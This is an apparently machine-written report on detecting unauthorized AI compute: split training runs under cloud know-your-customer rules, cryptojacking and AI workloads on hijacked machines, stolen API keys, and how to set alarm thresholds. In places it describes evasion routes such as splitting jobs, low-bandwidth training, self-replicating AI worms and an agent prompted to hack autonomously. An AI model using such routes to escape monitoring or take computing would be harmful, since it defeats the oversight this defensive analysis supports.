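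The links are not proof, because a company might train a separate model in each of the three jobs without breaking any rule. The timing of jobs 1 and 2 is weak evidence, because customers often start a new job when the last one ends. A transfer of a model-sized file from job 1's storage to job 2's would be stronger evidence. Inspectors could also ask for the training records.

The example uses estimates of the operations actually performed. Seferis and Fist's procedure uses the hardware's theoretical maximum, which is about three times as high here, so each of the four jobs would reach 10^26 by itself. This is harder to cheat because the figure comes from the invoice, but it would flag customers whose real total was only a third of the limit.

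The rate threshold would flag even more customers. Seferis and Fist give no number for it, but they want it low enough that a leading model would take three to four years to train below it. For 10^26 operations, that is about 10^18 per second, the peak speed of roughly 1,000 H100s. Exceeding this rate is enough to trigger an inspection, so splitting a fast run into pieces wouldn't avoid one. But any customer with 1,000 H100s doing work that might be training would also be due for inspection. The Google site in Nebraska that Epoch AI estimated at about 199,000 H100-equivalents could hold nearly 200 such customers.

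Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because only a few companies can pay for leading training runs. Many more can afford to rent 1,000 chips, so a regulator would probably need the linked totals to decide whom to inspect first.

### When linking fails

The second procedure starts from a single customer, so it depends on the identity check. If jobs 2 and 3 belonged to companies with no visible connection, the procedure as written would never compare them. Ansari describes know-your-customer checks that cover a company's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key staff and its stated purpose. Providers also have to use the same coded identifier for the same company, or a central body cannot add up that company's jobs.

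Seferis and Fist identify one technical reason the procedure could fail, which is that parallel jobs might barely need to communicate. The procedure would then have no data transfers to link. Some researchers have trained parts of a model separately and joined them afterward, though not at the scale of leading models. Detection would be even harder if the parts could also be small.

Seferis and Fist also argue that disguising a job can only add activity, never reduce the computing, speed or bandwidth that training needs. The argument is most convincing for the total amount of computing, but doubtful for bandwidth, because their paper cites training methods that need far less of it.

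The thresholds would also become outdated. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. No such limit would catch someone who removes the safeguards from an openly released model, because doing so takes very little computing.

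### What network records show

Most internet traffic is encrypted. A provider can see how much data a job sends, when, and to which addresses, but usually not what the data is.

In ordinary training, the gradients pooled after every step take up about as much space as the model itself, which is 800 GB for a model with 400 billion weights at two bytes per weight. Sending that much data between companies every few seconds would require an extraordinarily fast connection and leave an obvious record.

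Newer methods let each group of chips train alone for many steps before the groups combine results. Seferis and Fist cite experiments in which this reduced communication about 500-fold. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes INTELLECT-1, which many contributors trained over the internet using GPUs in different places. The groups of GPUs synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

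If jobs 2 and 3 were training the 800 GB model at that pace, each would send about 30 TB a day, or 1,200 TB over the 40 days. Seferis and Fist would set the alarm by multiplying the model's size by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. With 500,000 updates and a thousandfold reduction, the alarm would go off at 400 TB and catch these jobs. But a model with 10 billion weights, roughly the size of INTELLECT-1, would send only about 760 GB a day, as much as many ordinary customers transfer.

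Timing might help, since a day's network log would contain about 38 exchanges at regular intervals. Seferis and Fist expect this regularity to be recognizable, but Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably obscure it. I found no experiment that settles the question.

 Neither paper tested it on real traffic.

Infrequent synchronization between sites should leave each site's own power rhythm intact, but it weakens the evidence linking one site to another.

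Seferis and Fist would also flag as suspicious any job that looks like training and exchanges data with outside systems, because a normal training run has little reason to do so. That reasoning is becoming less reliable. Kryś and colleagues report that developers trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centers, and they expect power shortages to make this more common. Reinforcement learning can produce similar transfers. Regulators could ask developers to declare such connections in advance.

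### Sharing records between providers

Provider A may see job 2 sending data to an address at Provider B, but only Provider B knows which customer was using it. Kryś and colleagues therefore think parallel jobs will be difficult to detect unless providers share information. They also think work on customer checks and workload monitoring is progressing too slowly.

A shared record could contain only a coded customer identifier, the job's start and end times, its estimated number of operations, and the addresses and volumes of its largest transfers. Even this could expose a company's plans, so confidentiality is a serious objection.

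Early warnings would reduce the need for providers to share information with each other. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which providers count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A threshold of 10^26 operations equals about 82 million H100-hours at 34% utilization. A warning set at a quarter of that, about 20.5 million H100-hours, would have flagged each job in the example on its own, since each used 28.8 million.

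### Replies that do not depend on cloud records

Cloud records are no help if a developer owns its chips and spreads them over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assesses possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgments, not measurements:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
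| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Limiting bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends all but the first two. Rahman gives traffic monitoring a low rating, whereas Seferis and Fist are confident in data transfers. They differ partly because Rahman considers much smaller sites, whose traffic can fit within the capacity of an average US home connection.

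A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip. Spreading training over many sites is inefficient and takes more chips, so it is harder to assemble enough of them outside the registry. A server at a known location could also verify roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond of the message being sent, the chip must be less than 150 km away. However, most existing chips cannot be upgraded to support this, and a developer could add older, unregistered chips to a run.

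The same inefficiency helps whistleblower programs, because more sites need more people to install and maintain them. Rahman uses the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program as a model, which pays informants 10–30% of any resulting penalty. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting violations of chip export rules. Such programs have little influence on people working inside a foreign government's project.

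Financial records could reveal hardware purchases for a training run split across small, unregistered sites. Rahman estimates that training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B this way would take about $441 million of hardware. A private company would struggle to hide that much spending, and authorities could audit organizations they suspected of splitting up their orders.

Governments could also require owners to register smaller clusters. One proposed treaty would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a limit about 6,000 times lower than the 2023 executive order's. Rahman would add a memory limit of 1,280 GB, the amount in 16 H100s, because memory determines how large a model a site can hold. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality and raise the cost of a 10^25-operation run by about half.

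Rahman expects ordinary single servers to stay under the memory limit. That may not last, because eight of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks together already exceed both the memory and computing limits.

### The US proposal of January 2024

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft of the cloud rules that Executive Order 14110 had called for. The draft also drew on a 2021 order about malicious cyber activity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), it would mainly have required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report transactions with foreigners that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

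The identity check required at least a customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, and means and source of payment, according to Ankura's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI and US IaaS Providers*. The duties also applied to foreign resellers of US cloud services. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence and Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* notes that the draft let the Secretary of Commerce set the technical definition of a reportable model later.

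Because the reports would have gone to one department, officials could have compared jobs at different providers. But the reports would not have covered American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to include those whose computing use reached the level of leading models.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a March 2025 copy of the draft, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. Executive Order 14110 was no longer in force by that month.

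### The US rule of November 2026

US export controls long restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that these controls did not cover cloud computing, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

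A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this exception. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center supplying "significant" computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

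"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, close to the 1,000 or so implied by Seferis and Fist's rate threshold.

Sellers and data centers therefore need to know who owns their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. A data center that has already bought its chips also needs a license if it starts supplying such a company. If it was already supplying one, it has 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions. The license requirement depends on the customer and the amount of computing, so it can apply even if the operator doesn't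 know whether the customer is training a model.

The rule addresses one kind of splitting by adding up the computing supplied by "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to work as one. Two unconnected companies serving the same customer do not obviously fit that definition, and neither would necessarily know about the other. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues to raise.

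The type of workload does matter for one exemption, because the rule requires no license for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The ownership records don't show whether a customer's chips are running a recommender system or training a language model, so an operator relying on this exemption needs another way to check.

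## Finding hijacked machines: evidence from botnets and cryptojacking

Customer checks apply only to people who rent or buy computing, so they don't cover an intruder who takes over other people's computers. Such an intruder could spread AI work over many victims so that none of them loses much. Criminals have run botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers under one operator's remote control, for more than two decades, and many botnets mine cryptocurrency. Their history is the best available guide to whether anyone would notice AI work on hijacked machines.

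Spreading the work gives more people a chance to notice it. If each of *n* victims independently has a probability *p* of noticing within a month, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each victim independently has a 1% chance of noticing the intrusion, the chance that at least one notices is 63% for 100 victims and over 99.99% for 1,000. But victims with the same gap in their monitoring may all miss it, and one who notices may wipe the machine without learning that others were hijacked.

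Discovery usually starts with the machine's behavior, its network contacts, or an unexpected bill or slowdown.

### Behavior on the machine

*STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, lists unusual processor activity on idle machines as a common sign of cryptocurrency mining. On busy machines, the amount of activity is a poor guide, so researchers look for patterns peculiar to mining, which repeats the same calculation for hours.

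In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) detected mining with the main processor's built-in counters, which track events such as completed instructions and memory reads. On each of two laptops, they made 50 recordings of each of 11 cryptocurrencies being mined and 50 of each of 11 demanding ordinary tasks, such as games and video calls. Each recording lasted 30 seconds and tracked 28 kinds of event ten times a second. A random forest separated mining from the other tasks with 99.9–100% accuracy, and five-second recordings worked almost as well.

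The test conditions were favorable because the team recorded each program separately, restarting the laptop each time, and trained the classifier on other recordings of the same tasks on the same laptop. The classifier also recognized Bitcoin-mining programs missing from its training data, because they all perform the same core calculation. But a classifier trained on one processor model did not work on another.

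CPU counters can also miss mining on a GPU. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes earlier work in which these counters detected mining on CPUs with 96% accuracy but were not enough to detect GPU mining.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MagTracer*, put a magnetic sensor outside the computer, beyond the reach of an intruder's software. Mining is so repetitive that the field around the GPU's power cables fluctuates at a characteristic frequency, about 1.5 kHz on one model. The sensor itself cost about $3. Across 14 GPU models, the system detected over 98% of mining on average, with false alarms below 0.7%. Harder conditions lowered the detection rate:

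| Test | Mining detected |
|---|---|
| Room with more than 30 servers | 97.4% |
| Mining active more than 23% of the time | Over 81% |
| Classifier trained on one GPU model and tested on 13 others | 83.3% on average; 49% at worst |
| Most effective disguise aimed at the detector | 70.6% |
| Mining alongside very demanding graphics programs | Under 50% |

In the last case the graphics programs cut the miner's speed by more than 79%, so the intruder gained little. A more important limit for AI is that Xiao and colleagues counted AI training among the harmless tasks. Their mining detector would probably not flag a hijacked GPU that is training a model.

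Work since 2025 has moved closer to real cloud conditions. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran 123 samples of real mining malware on 50 virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine). Their software tracks system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, first to pick out suspicious machines and then to examine the programs on them. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the first stage scored 96% and the second 92%. The monitoring added 0.06% to each machine's processor load.

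Even so, the malware dated from 2021, and 100 of the 123 samples came from one family. The legitimate work was five common server programs. For the first stage, the training and test data came from different minutes of the same runs, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch malware that is new to it.

Newer work also combines several readings. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded a data-center GPU during training, inference and a stand-in for mining. During the stand-in, the GPU's counters showed idle computing units but a clock speed of about 2,400 MHz. A monitor that tracked only utilization would have missed it. Real miners usually keep those units busy, so the result supports checking several counters more than it shows how miners behave.

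### Network contacts

Miners rarely make money working alone, so most join a mining pool, a service that hands out work and shares the rewards. A hijacked machine has to keep contacting the pool, directly or through a relay. This traffic is light but persistent. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded one miner running in a web browser that exchanged only about 11 packets a minute, but did so for 40 hours.

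Administrators can block the addresses of known mining pools, but pools change addresses and most now encrypt their traffic. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the timing and size of packets, which encryption doesn't hide. Their system then contacts each suspected pool, posing as a miner, and checks whether the reply follows a mining protocol. This second step reduced false alarms to under 5%, compared with an industry average they put at about 30%.

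The classifier's combined precision and recall score was 99%, but the traffic in the study was very different from the mix in a 2026 data center. The team generated most of the mining traffic on a controlled network and took the ordinary traffic from a 2017 dataset of 25 users.

### Bills and slowdowns

Mining slows a machine's other work and uses electricity, but Gangwal and colleagues note that victims often discover it only after the damage is done. An accelerator drawing 700 W uses about 500 kWh a month, which at 10 cents per kWh costs about $50, an amount that a company with many servers could easily overlook.

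A cloud customer might notice sooner, because new machines started by an intruder raise the bill. At, say, $3 per accelerator-hour, each accelerator adds about $2,200 a month. Large bills also expose stolen access to hosted models, which Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) says has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. But if the intruder uses idle time on a machine that the victim already rents by the hour, the bill stays the same.

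### What investigators have found

Field cases involve far more machines than laboratory tests, and some last for years. The Sality botnet had been active since at least 2003 when US and European authorities disrupted it on August 31, 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* that the operation cut off more than 15,000 infected computers. Sality survived for 23 years, which may be longer than it stayed hidden. Its machines communicated directly with one another, so the authorities had no central server to take over.

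Even the size of a known botnet is hard to establish. The Sality botnet controlled up to a million machines at its peak, but investigators linked it to more than 11 million internet addresses, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Networks often reassign addresses, so one machine can use many over the years.

Mining botnets can also be large. In 2019 the security company Guardicore found one on more than 50,000 servers, according to CoinGeek's *50000 servers infected as cryptojacking hits new heights*. Park and colleagues cite a miner called WatchDog that ran undetected for two years.

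Criminals now specifically target AI hardware. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes intruders installing cryptocurrency miners on image-generation servers, which often have powerful GPUs. The Hacker News reports on a campaign whose operators, Microsoft believes, targeted likely owners of high-performance GPUs rather than a larger number of ordinary machines.

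Some of these intrusions also last a long time. Cybernews researchers found 98 servers running OpenWebUI, a program for using language models through a browser, that did not require a login. Intruders had already compromised 45, and another 33 showed signs of compromise, according to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*. Some infected servers stayed online for over a year.

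A detector that is highly accurate in the laboratory helps servers like these only if their owners install it and read its alarms, and owners who leave a server open to anyone may well do neither.

Outside researchers made most of these discoveries by scanning the internet or studying malware. Outsiders may be overrepresented, since security companies publicize what they find, while an administrator who deletes a miner has little reason to announce it.

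Intruders have also begun to run AI on victims' machines. In September 2026, Google reported that China-linked hackers were doing so inside breached clouds (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*). This gave the hackers free computing and made them harder for outsiders to monitor.

Such work can also be brief. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents from a victim's cloud to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours, so a monthly bill would have come too late to stop it. The language model itself may have run outside that cloud.

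### The cases nobody has found

All these figures leave out undiscovered intrusions. Suppose intruders hijack 100 machines, the owners find 60 within a month, and nobody ever finds the other 40. Someone who saw only the published cases would conclude that discovery always takes less than a month.

Surveys carried out on a single day, like the one of OpenWebUI servers, tend instead to overrepresent long infections, because an intrusion that lasts a year is about 12 times as likely to be under way on that day as one that lasts a month. They still miss infections that leave no outward sign.

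Trends in cryptojacking are also hard to measure. Gangwal and colleagues cite 52.7 million cryptojacking "hits" recorded by the security company SonicWall in the first half of 2019, and Park and colleagues cite more than 300 million incidents from the same company for 2023. Mining may have become more common, or SonicWall may have monitored more machines and recognized more malware.

Two independent searches of the same machines can give a rough estimate of how many infected machines both missed. If one search finds *a* infected machines, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is about *ab*/*m*. For example, if the searches find 60 and 50 machines, with 30 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain undetected. Both searches tend to find the machines that are easiest to detect, which raises *m* and makes the estimate too low.

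Decoy servers avoid part of this problem because researchers can record everything that visitors do. *OllamaDrama* (2026) used decoys that looked like exposed language-model servers. Some visitors sent prompts directly to the model, and there were also attempts to install mining software. A decoy shows what intruders try to do, but not how long an ordinary owner would take to notice an intrusion.

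### How AI work differs from mining

Inference lacks many of the features that expose a miner, but large models need hardware that most hijacked computers don't have:

| Feature | Mining | AI work | Effect on discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Steady and repetitive | Inference varies with requests | Harder |
| Software | Known mining programs | Programs the owner may already use | Harder |
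| Outside contacts | Regular contact with a pool | Prompts and replies, with no pool | Harder |
| GPU memory | About 4 GB | About 54 GB for a model with 27 billion weights | Easier |
| Traffic between machines | Very little | Heavy in ordinary training; little if each machine runs its own model | Easier for training |

The memory figure for mining comes from Xiao and colleagues. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran the 27-billion-weight model on a single A100 in laboratory tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves to other machines (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). At two bytes per weight, the model's weights take up 54 GB. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce this to about 14 GB, which fits on a good gaming GPU.

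Either figure rules out most botnets as hosts for such a model. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) describes a botnet that was larger than Sality at its peak, but a TV box has far too little memory. Defenders looking for AI workloads on hijacked machines can therefore concentrate on those with large GPUs. The owners of these machines also have more reason to watch them, although the OpenWebUI cases show that many do not.

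An intruder must also download the model, unless it is already on the machine. A 54 GB download might stand out on an office computer, but a server that hosts language models routinely downloads files of that size.

Inference on a neglected AI server is more worrying than ordinary training across many hijacked machines, because the training would create heavy network traffic that could expose it. The server's owner expects the GPU to be busy, and even conspicuous cryptominers have lasted more than a year on such servers.

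A few hijacked GPUs could also support a much larger network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that ran language models on the computers it took over. In 15 experiments of a week each on a network of 33 machines, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Machines with GPUs could run the model for copies of the worm on weaker machines. This would concentrate the computing on a few machines and create traffic between them and the rest, both of which could help a defender. But the researchers used a deliberately vulnerable network and did not try to make the worm stealthy, so the experiments don't show how quickly the owner of a real network would notice it.

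Small models can run without large GPUs. Malware that uses a large language model has usually had to contact an outside AI service, which can revoke its access and whose addresses defenders can monitor. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) tested the small model built into the Chrome browser and found that it could carry out a multi-step cyber operation on its own. The model uses little computing power and is part of ordinary software, so a defender would be more likely to notice what the malware does to the computer than to notice the model running.

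## Finding stolen access to hosted AI models

A thief can use a large language model without hijacking hardware. Companies that host models charge customers for the text sent to the model and the text it generates. A customer's program uses an API key, a string of characters that works like a password and identifies the account to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the customer's expense.

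Power meters and accelerator telemetry would not reveal stolen access to a hosted model. The provider's chips are running a model the provider meant to run, for an account in good standing, and the amount of work matches the bill. Only the sender of the requests is unauthorized, so the evidence is in the account's records. The provider holds most of those records, but the customer knows better which requests its own staff and software should be making.

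### The first documented cases

In May 2024, the security company Sysdig named the theft of access to hosted AI models "LLMjacking". In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) describes intruders who took cloud credentials from a web server with a known security flaw. They then used a tool that could test credentials against ten AI services.

The intruders first sent requests that were bound to fail, because they could learn from the error messages whether the credentials worked without running a real query. They also checked whether the account was recording prompts. A customer who noticed these checks could have canceled the credentials before the intruders ran up a bill.

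Brucato does not say how long the intruders had the credentials before Sysdig noticed. Sysdig had also set up extra logging to study the attack, so an ordinary customer might have taken much longer. The cost in the report, over $46,000 a day, is a worst case rather than an actual bill:

500,000 tokens per minute × $0.016 per 1,000 tokens × 1,440 minutes × 4 regions = $46,080

The first number is the most Amazon's service would process for one customer in one region (a group of data centers in one part of the world).

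By July 2024, according to CyberInsider, Sysdig was seeing ten times as many of these requests, most of them for role-playing conversations. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* bases its account of the growth on attacks the company observed and on victims' social media posts. This is good evidence that the practice was spreading, though it doesn't reliably show how common it was.

Microsoft first noticed a different group by the content it was generating. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that in late July 2024 the company discovered someone using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the group Storm-2139. Some members wrote the tools and others sold access to buyers, who often used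 it to make sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft sued ten unnamed people on December 19, 2024. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* lists claims under US laws on computer fraud, copyright, trademarks and racketeering. A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. The company later named four defendants in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals.

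Microsoft's account doesn't include the cost or the date of the first theft. The lawsuit came almost five months after Microsoft discovered the theft, but the thieves could have started days or months before the discovery.

Both cases involve an open-source program that lets many people use a pool of accounts without seeing the keys. Brucato saw signs of it, and Microsoft alleges in its amended complaint that a defendant in Illinois had access to a program of the same name. Since the program is public, this is weak evidence that the same people were involved.

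### Larger losses in 2026

Stolen access has since become a business. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled cases in 2026 in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. At some organizations, the charges reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* puts the time needed to reach $100,000 at minutes, but the Google report that Muncaster quotes puts it at hours.

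*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes two incidents. In one, a reseller charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a victim with almost $1 million in costs, equal to nearly 17,000 monthly payments. Customers on a flat fee have no reason to limit their use, so a reseller's traffic can grow large enough to stand out. In the other incident, thieves made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second.

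Several victims had never switched on the AI services that the thieves used, so the earliest clear sign would have been the activation of those services. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorized activation as a critical security incident.

The news accounts do not say how quickly the victims noticed. A bill growing by $100,000 a day would reach $1 million in ten days, but the two figures may come from different victims.

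Some of these thefts begin with a key that stayed valid for too long. Red Sky Alliance describes intruders who entered an Amazon account with a leaked long-lived credential and used it to access paid models. A credential that expired within hours would have been much less useful to them. Red Sky Alliance also mentions a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 model providers.

### The October 2026 agent

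On October 21, 2026, Priti More and Susmit Yenkar of the security company Symantec published research on a malicious AI agent that searched the internet for models it could use without paying. Several news outlets reported on the agent that month.

Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer, the agent's operators sent the decoy their full instructions, apparently believing a real model would carry them out. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports that they instructed the model to look for new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency miners. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

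The agent did none of this while Symantec was watching. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the decoy did not run the attackers' tools. The 100,000 steps are therefore a limit that people wrote into a prompt, and the research does not show how many the agent could complete before it failed or needed help. People also wrote the instructions, supplied about 74 tools and stood to profit. The case is evidence that criminals want to automate this work, but not that an AI system chose to steal computing for itself.

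Zenity Labs recorded an earlier attempt on March 19, 2026, in which someone connected an exposed model to a set of 150 hacking tools through an ordinary desktop program. On June 12, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig also cites a count of about 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machine.

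The October agent looked for servers like these and for gateways, which are programs that connect a company's software to several paid models. The owner of an exposed server loses processing time but isn't billed for each request, so a spending alert would not help. The owner would have to check the server's request log or notice that the GPU was busy.

A full run of the agent on a paid account should leave a large trace. If the model read 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results at each step, 100,000 steps would cost about $6,000 at $3 per million tokens.

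### Warning signs in account records

The cases suggest several signals, and the earliest ones appear before the thief has spent much:

| Signal | When it can appear | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failed permission checks or invalid requests | While the thief is testing the credentials | A programming mistake |
| Activation of an AI service the company has never used | Before the first real query | A new project |
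| Several new keys or service accounts, some soon deleted | As the thief expands access | Automated software deployment |
| Requests from a new location or network | At the first request | A traveling employee or a new server |
| A model or region the company does not normally use | At the first request | A trial of a new model |
| A sudden rise in requests | Within minutes | A product launch or a software bug |
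| A spending alert | After the provider has calculated the charges | Any of the above |

No single signal proves that access was stolen, and the reports on these cases do not measure how often each signal detects theft or raises a false alarm. For example, Brucato's published detection rule flags every invalid request of one type to Amazon's model service. It would have caught the 2024 intruders, but it would also flag a legitimate programmer's typo.

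Signals are more informative in combination. An invalid request from a company's own office is probably a mistake. If the request comes from a country where the company has no staff and someone then activates a new model, the administrator has good reason to cancel the key before investigating.

Location is less useful if the thief goes through the victim's gateway, because the provider then sees requests coming from the usual server. Gateways are also attractive targets because they can hold the keys to several services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks in which intruders exploited a gateway called LiteLLM and harvested credentials. The provider's records may show only the gateway's address, so a company that uses a gateway needs its own record of who sent each request.

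### Missing logs and late bills

A customer can act on these signals only if a log records them. In the 2024 case, Amazon's general activity log recorded which account called which model, when, and from what address. The customer had to configure a separate log to record the prompts, the replies, and how many tokens each request used. Without that log, a customer could count the requests but would have trouble telling 1,000 short questions from 1,000 long documents.

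Recording every prompt creates confidentiality problems, but it may discourage thieves. According to Brucato, the program for pooling accounts did not use any Amazon key with this logging switched on. If other thieves are as careful, stolen use will concentrate in the accounts with the poorest records.

Spending alerts can arrive late because they depend on billing data, and providers often calculate charges in batches. Suppose a thief spends $100,000 a day, the customer has set an alert at $1,000, and charges take eight hours to appear. The thief passes that amount after about 14 minutes, but the alert doesn't arrive until the bill is around $34,000. In the incident with 500,000 requests, the alert might have come after the last request.

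An alert on the number of requests can be much faster than one on spending because it doesn't wait for the provider to calculate the cost. But neither stops the spending by itself, and someone has to be available to read the alert.

A quota limits spending because the provider rejects requests above a set rate. If the customer in Brucato's worst case had needed only one region and 5,000 tokens a minute, quotas at that level would have cut the maximum loss from $46,080 a day to about $115. A busy company would need a higher quota. If a thief used all of it, the provider would also reject the company's own requests, and those unexpected rejections are another warning sign.

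Quotas have to cover the whole organization to be effective. TechRadar quotes Google on a thief who got around rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts. The thief also tracked the cost of the theft on the victim's billing page, which the victim could also have monitored.

### Thieves who use very little

A person who steals a key for private use and sends a few dozen requests a day would produce few of these signals after the first login. As with hijacked machines, the published cases probably leave out many of the hardest thieves to notice.

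Suppose a company spends an average of $3,300 a day on AI models and the total typically varies by about $500 from day to day. A thief adds $20. Averaging over *n* days reduces the random variation by a factor of √*n*, so the number of days before the increase reaches three times the remaining variation is

*n* = (3 × 500/20)² = 5,625

That is more than 15 years, even on the unrealistic assumption that the company's own use never changes.

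Separate totals for each key make the same theft much easier to see. If the stolen key belongs to a small internal tool that normally costs $5 a day, give or take $2, the extra $20 on the first day is ten times the usual variation. If the key belongs to a program the company no longer runs, any use is suspicious. Google's advice to restrict each key to particular models also helps, because a thief who tries a different model gets an error that the customer can see.

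The provider can also compare activity across customers. A few requests a day may look normal in each of 50 accounts, but 50 unrelated companies have little reason to send requests from the same IP address. This comparison would work better against a reseller with many stolen keys than against someone who uses only one.

Replacing keys regularly limits the loss even if nobody detects the theft. With a new key every 30 days, a thief who spends $20 a day can take at most $600 before the old key stops working. The protection fails if the thief can also read the new key, for instance through continued access to the gateway that stores it.

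## Setting the alarm threshold when unauthorized use is rare

Lowering a detector's alarm threshold catches more unauthorized workloads but also flags more permitted ones. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the fraction of monitored workloads that are unauthorized. If such workloads are rare enough, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

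### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is true:

*P* = *dπ* / [*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)]

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *π* the base rate. The numerator is the share of everything monitored that is unauthorized and triggers an alarm. The denominator is the share that triggers an alarm for any reason.

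The same arithmetic applies to disease screening and to banks looking for money laundering. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness. Slides from the University of British Columbia (2012) give typical numbers: a million log entries a day, one or two intrusions that leave ten entries each, and one security officer to respond. If there were two intrusions, a detector that caught all 20 entries and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would give the officer about 1,000 false flags a day, and only about 2% of all flags would be true.

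When *π* is very small, *P* is roughly *dπ*/*f*. Raising the detection rate *d* from 87% to 100% then increases *P* by only about 15%, while cutting the false-alarm rate *f* to a tenth makes an alarm almost ten times as likely to be true.

### Three illustrations

These examples combine error rates from the 2026 experiments with invented numbers of machines and an invented base rate. They are illustrations, not forecasts.

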